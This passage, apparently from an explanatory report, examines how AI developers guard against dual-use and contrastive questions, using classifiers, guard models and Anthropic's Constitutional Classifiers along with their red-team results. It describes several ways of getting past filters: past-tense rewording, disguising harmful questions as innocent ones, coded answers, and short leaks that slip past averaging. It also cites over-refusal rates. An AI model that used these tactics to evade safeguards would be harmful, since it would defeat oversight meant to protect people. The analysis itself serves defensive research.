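Anthropic has moved in a similar direction to OpenAI. Yuan and colleagues note that Anthropic's training for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, already favoured answers that were both within policy and more helpful, though without an explicit score for indirect help. In its card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reports on requests with an ambiguous context separately from clearly harmful and clearly harmless ones. This is sensible for dual-use requests, because a model could do well on both clear groups and still handle the cases between them badly.

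Anthropic's newer models also try to resolve the ambiguity by asking. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 raises concerns about a request's purpose earlier than its predecessor did, for example by asking what something is for before making it. Asking could help when a good reason would change the right response, although users can lie. It wouldn't help the study assistant, which must withhold the quiz answer from honest pupils too. On tests of cybersecurity requests in a coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones. This is what greater caution would produce, though the model's judgement may have improved as well.

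For its most capable models, Anthropic relies on separate classifiers to handle much of the dual-use material. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, are the same model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, while most organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Fable's classifiers block most biology research tasks and high-risk cybersecurity work, such as writing code that exploits a security flaw. The safeguards can also allow some tasks within a subject while blocking others. In its card for the previous version, Anthropic says that Fable is allowed to search source code for security flaws.

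A blocked user still gets an answer, but from an older model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 takes over for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. This limits the risk by using a less capable model, whereas safe-completion has a capable model withhold part of what it knows. In early testing, Fable 5.2 triggered about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says its protection is just as strong. The number of blocks can't confirm that, because it doesn't show how many of the requests that now get through should have been blocked. For a comparative question, the older model may be a weak safeguard if the restricted item is simple and the older model also knows it, as with 5/6.

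## What can filters outside the model catch?

Filters can stop much of what a model's training lets through, at least on the subjects they cover. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) added filters for chemical weapons to a version of Claude, which raised the share of disguised harmful requests it blocked from 14% to more than 95%. But developers train filters on examples too, and nobody seems to have tested the leading ones on contrastive questions.

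### Three places for a check

A filter is a separate program, usually a guard model, that can block a request or an answer regardless of what the assistant would do. It can check the request before the assistant starts, the answer, or both together.

If a filter blocks the request, the assistant never writes anything harmful. But contrastive questions are hard to catch from the request alone. When the pupil asks how the right answer to question 4 differs from 2/5, the request doesn't contain the quiz answer and reads like ordinary schoolwork. To catch it, the filter would have to work out what a full reply would reveal.

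A filter that reads the answer doesn't have to predict it, and the wording of the question matters less. But if the filter gives the whole text one score, it may pass an answer that mixes harmful and harmless material, much as GPT-4 gave such answers low harm scores. Llama Guard 3, an open guard model from Meta, gives one yes-or-no verdict once the answer is complete, according to *ReasoningGuard* (2025). One verdict is enough if the filter has learned to flag any harmful part, but it comes too late if the assistant shows its answer word by word.

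A filter can catch some leaks only if it reads both the question and the reply. If a pupil asks how a quiz answer compares with 2/5, the reply "It is larger by 13/30" gives away the answer only when read with the question.

People also find it hard to judge whether an answer is harmful. In *WILDGUARD*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) had three people label each of 1,725 exchanges. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the labellers' agreement was 0.72 on whether the model had refused, 0.55 on whether the request was harmful and 0.50 on whether the answer was harmful. An early version of the team's guard model mislabelled several kinds of answer, most of which complied but added caveats or warnings. The researchers added more such answers to the training data. Their examples also include prompts they call "contrastive", which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones,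 not requests for a comparison.

### Filters that judge or rewrite the request

A request filter can share a weakness with the model it protects, as happened with OpenAI's first reasoning models, from 2024. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the filters in front of o1-mini and o1-preview blocked an average of 78% of direct harmful requests but, as mentioned earlier, only 27% of past-tense ones. The researchers had no access to the filters and had changed the tense to get past the models, not the filters.

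One filter, the Structure Rewriting Guardrail from Broomfield and colleagues, uses a model to rewrite the request as a plain English instruction, then sends that instruction to the assistant. If the assistant refuses, the user gets the refusal. Otherwise, the assistant answers the original request. An allowed request takes three model calls instead of one, plus a check for refusal.

The researchers tested the guardrail on GPT-4o with two kinds of attack that spread a request over several pictures. They compared it with NeMo Guardrails, a widely used system from Nvidia. The last column gives $d'$, calculated as before, which measures how well a system tells harmful requests from harmless ones.

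| System | Attack success rate | Over-refusal | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 44% | 13% | 1.3 |
| With NeMo Guardrails | 7% | 42% | 1.7 |
| With the Structure Rewriting Guardrail | 6% | 17% | 2.5 |

Both systems stopped most of the attacks, but NeMo did so largely by refusing more of everything. The rewriting clearly improved GPT-4o's judgement.

This result may not carry over to contrastive questions, which are already in plain English. If the guardrail restates the pupil's question as a request to explain why 2/5 is wrong, the study assistant would accept the restatement, and the guardrail would then let it answer the original question and reveal 5/6. If the restatement instead asks for the answer to question 4, the assistant would refuse, and the pupil would get no help with the mistake. In the nearest test, Sachdeva and colleagues tried a simpler paraphrase defence, and more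 than half of the contrastive questions still succeeded against GPT-4o.

IntentionReasoner, a guard model from August 2025, can change a request before passing it to the assistant. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained it on about 163,000 requests to reason about what the user wants and choose one of four labels, from completely harmless to completely harmful. It rejects requests it labels completely harmful. If a request is borderline harmful, it removes the risky part and passes on the rest. It can also reword harmless requests to get better answers, though this improved a large model's answers only slightly.

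The researchers compared IntentionReasoner with 12 other guard models on six collections of requests. On average, the other models let through 31% of the harmful requests and blocked 13% of the harmless ones. The largest version of IntentionReasoner, which has 7 billion parameters, let through 1.2% and blocked 0.0%. The researchers also used 50 requests to test five kinds of attack on GPT-4o, guarded by either IntentionReasoner or the strongest model from each of five other families. The table shows the results for these six guard models.

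| Guard model | Harmful requests let through | Harmless requests blocked | Attacks that succeeded on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 40% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 47% | 8% | 31% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 22% | 14% | 24% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 7% | 18% | 10% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 37% | 7% | 7% |
| WildGuard 7B | 6% | 20% | 6% |
| IntentionReasoner 7B | 1% | 0% | 1% |

The scoring in the first two columns of results favors IntentionReasoner. For the other models, any wrong label on a harmless request counted as over-refusal. For IntentionReasoner, only the most severe label counted, so it could call a harmless request borderline harmful and rewrite it without penalty. WildGuard, the guard model from Rao and colleagues, also judged whether the rewritten requests were safe, both during training and in the test. IntentionReasoner may therefore have learned to write requests that WildGuard in particular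 would label safe. The attacks on GPT-4o are a better comparison because Llama Guard 3 judged the answers for all the guard models, although the researchers had also used Llama Guard 3 to check their training labels.

Depending on its size and settings, IntentionReasoner wrote 184 to 272 tokens per request on average. GuardReasoner, which also reasons, wrote about 290 to 300. The assistant can't start on a request until the filter finishes this text, so every user waits, including the great majority who ask harmless questions.

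Rewriting would suit the study assistant better than blocking, because the guard model could change the pupil's question to one about 1/4 + 1/5. But if the guard model labels the question completely harmless, the question goes through unchanged and nothing checks the answer.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic put one filter on the request and another on the answer. They start from a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of permitted and restricted content. A language model writes requests and answers for each item on the list, and software translates, paraphrases or otherwise varies them. The researchers then train the filters on these examples and ordinary harmless conversations.

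Anthropic researchers first tested a strict prototype filter covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited 405 people to find a single method that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, and offered up to $15,000 for one. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody had gotten answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product.

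The most successful participants often reworded a harmful question as an innocent-looking one, and this tactic is the part of the test most relevant to comparisons. Sharma and colleagues think these participants mostly exploited the grading, and that many of the high-scoring answers they got were much less useful than an unprotected model's. The researchers also acknowledge that their grading did not reliably separate general knowledge from usable instructions.

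Filtering both requests and answers stopped more of the participants' attempts than filtering requests alone. In a sample of these attempts, about 14% succeeded against Claude's safety training alone. A request filter reduced this to 2%, and adding an answer filter reduced it to 0.5%.

The version that blocked more than 95% of disguised requests was more practical. It increased refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points, or about one conversation in 260, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The increase in refusals was larger for harmless questions about chemistry. The filters have since had at least one serious failure. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, participants in a bug bounty programme found a single method that got past the filters on many questions.

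Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a successor filter that reads the request and the answer together. They made this change after finding that attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless text or have the model answer in coded language. A coded answer can look innocent unless the filter also reads the request that set up the code.

The first combined filter used 50% more compute than the older pair, so the researchers put a lighter check in front of it. This check screens out the easy cases and passes the doubtful ones to a second step that uses more compute. Designers of image-recognition software used the same idea in 2001, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). In Anthropic's final version, the first step is a probe, a simple formula applied to the activations Claude already produces while writing.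 The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate guard model, and the system combines the scores from both.

| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of filters | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Combined filter | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Combined filter in two steps | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
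| Final version, with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is that the filters need less computation. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final version's refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, with the 0.38% from the 2025 study, but when they measured the older pair of filters themselves, it refused only 0.073%. By that measure, refusals fell by about a third, and the two intermediate versions refused even less than the final one.

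The gain in robustness is harder to measure because the testers found so few weaknesses. If the older pair and the first combined filter were equally strong, chance alone would produce a gap at least this favourable to the new one about a quarter of the time. Testers found 8 weaknesses in 993,000 attempts on the three newer systems together, less than half the older rate. This is better evidence of a gain, but the questions and rewards changed between tests. Experts outside the bounty programme also broke the two-step version across all the questions, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

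### Scoring an answer as it appears

Both generations of Anthropic's filters can stop an answer partway through, because they update the score as the assistant writes. This solves part of the problem of mixed answers, since a harmful passage can trigger a block even if the rest of the answer is harmless, and the user keeps whatever came before it. The pupil might receive the explanation of why 2/5 is wrong and lose only the end of the reply.

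But the filter has to react in time. Sharma and colleagues cut off each answer where their filter would have stopped it, then checked the part the user would already have seen. That part was harmful in about 1.2% of attacks. A bug in the software around the prototype also let some participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter flagged an answer.

Training such a filter is awkward because each example has one label for the whole exchange. If the label is "harmful", simple training would teach the filter that the harmless opening is harmful too. Cunningham and colleagues' probe avoids this in two steps. It gives each token a score $z_t$, where a value above 0 means that harm is more likely than not, and averages the scores over the last $M = 16$ tokens:

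$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}.$$

Training then weights the error at each token by

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(\bar z_{t'})}.$$

Suppose an answer has 100 scored positions, 95 with an average of −4 and 5 with an average of 4. The five high-scoring positions get more than 99% of the weight, whereas equal weighting would give them 5%. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, as long as it flags the harmful passage.

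Averaging prevents false alarms from a single odd token, but it could hide a very short leak. If 5/6 takes up three tokens with scores of 4 and the 13 tokens around it score −4, the average is −2.5 and the probe doesn't react. The real risk may be smaller, since the activations for later tokens also reflect what came before, and the working system uses a slightly different average. Weapons instructions are also much longer than a quiz answer. It would make sense for the school to search the reply for 5/6 as well, though this would miss "larger by 13/30".

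### Updating a filter

The strongest practical argument for filters is that developers can change them without retraining the assistant. If the school sets a new quiz every day, it can't retrain its study assistant every night, but it can give a filter the new answers. Sharma and colleagues adapt their filters to a new threat by editing the constitution, generating new examples and retraining the filters.

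A separate guard model can also stop attacks that instructions to the assistant don't. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compared seven safeguards on a model that attackers could break 74% of the time. The guard model cut that rate to 3%. Five of the other six, including a prompt meant to encourage refusal, changed it by no more than the margin of error. These figures cover only attacks, so they don't show how many harmless requests the guard model would block.

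Like refusal training, filters are limited by the examples they are trained on. Sharma and colleagues found that more training data and more kinds of rewording generally made their filters better, which suggests that a filter can miss a form of question that its examples lack. Filters can still work beyond their examples, since the figure of more than 95% comes from attacks reworded in ways absent from the filters' training. A filter on the answer should depend even less on the form of the question, because it needs examples of restricted material surrounded by harmless text, whatever question produced them.

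Subject matter is a firmer limit on these filters. Anthropic built them for weapons, whereas most of the requests in the study of contrastive questions concerned illegal activity or fraud. The published constitution for chemical weapons lists phishing and Ponzi schemes among the content the filter should let through, so the filter is designed to let through a contrastive question about fraud, presumably because other safeguards are supposed to deal with it.

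The same constitution lists writing a comparative essay as a harmless task. One item among dozens is weak evidence, but a filter trained on many harmless comparisons and few harmful ones could learn to treat the comparative form as a sign of safety.

The published tests of the Structure Rewriting Guardrail, IntentionReasoner and both generations of Constitutional Classifiers don't appear to include contrastive questions. Sachdeva and colleagues did try one request filter, a perplexity filter, on such questions, but it made no difference.
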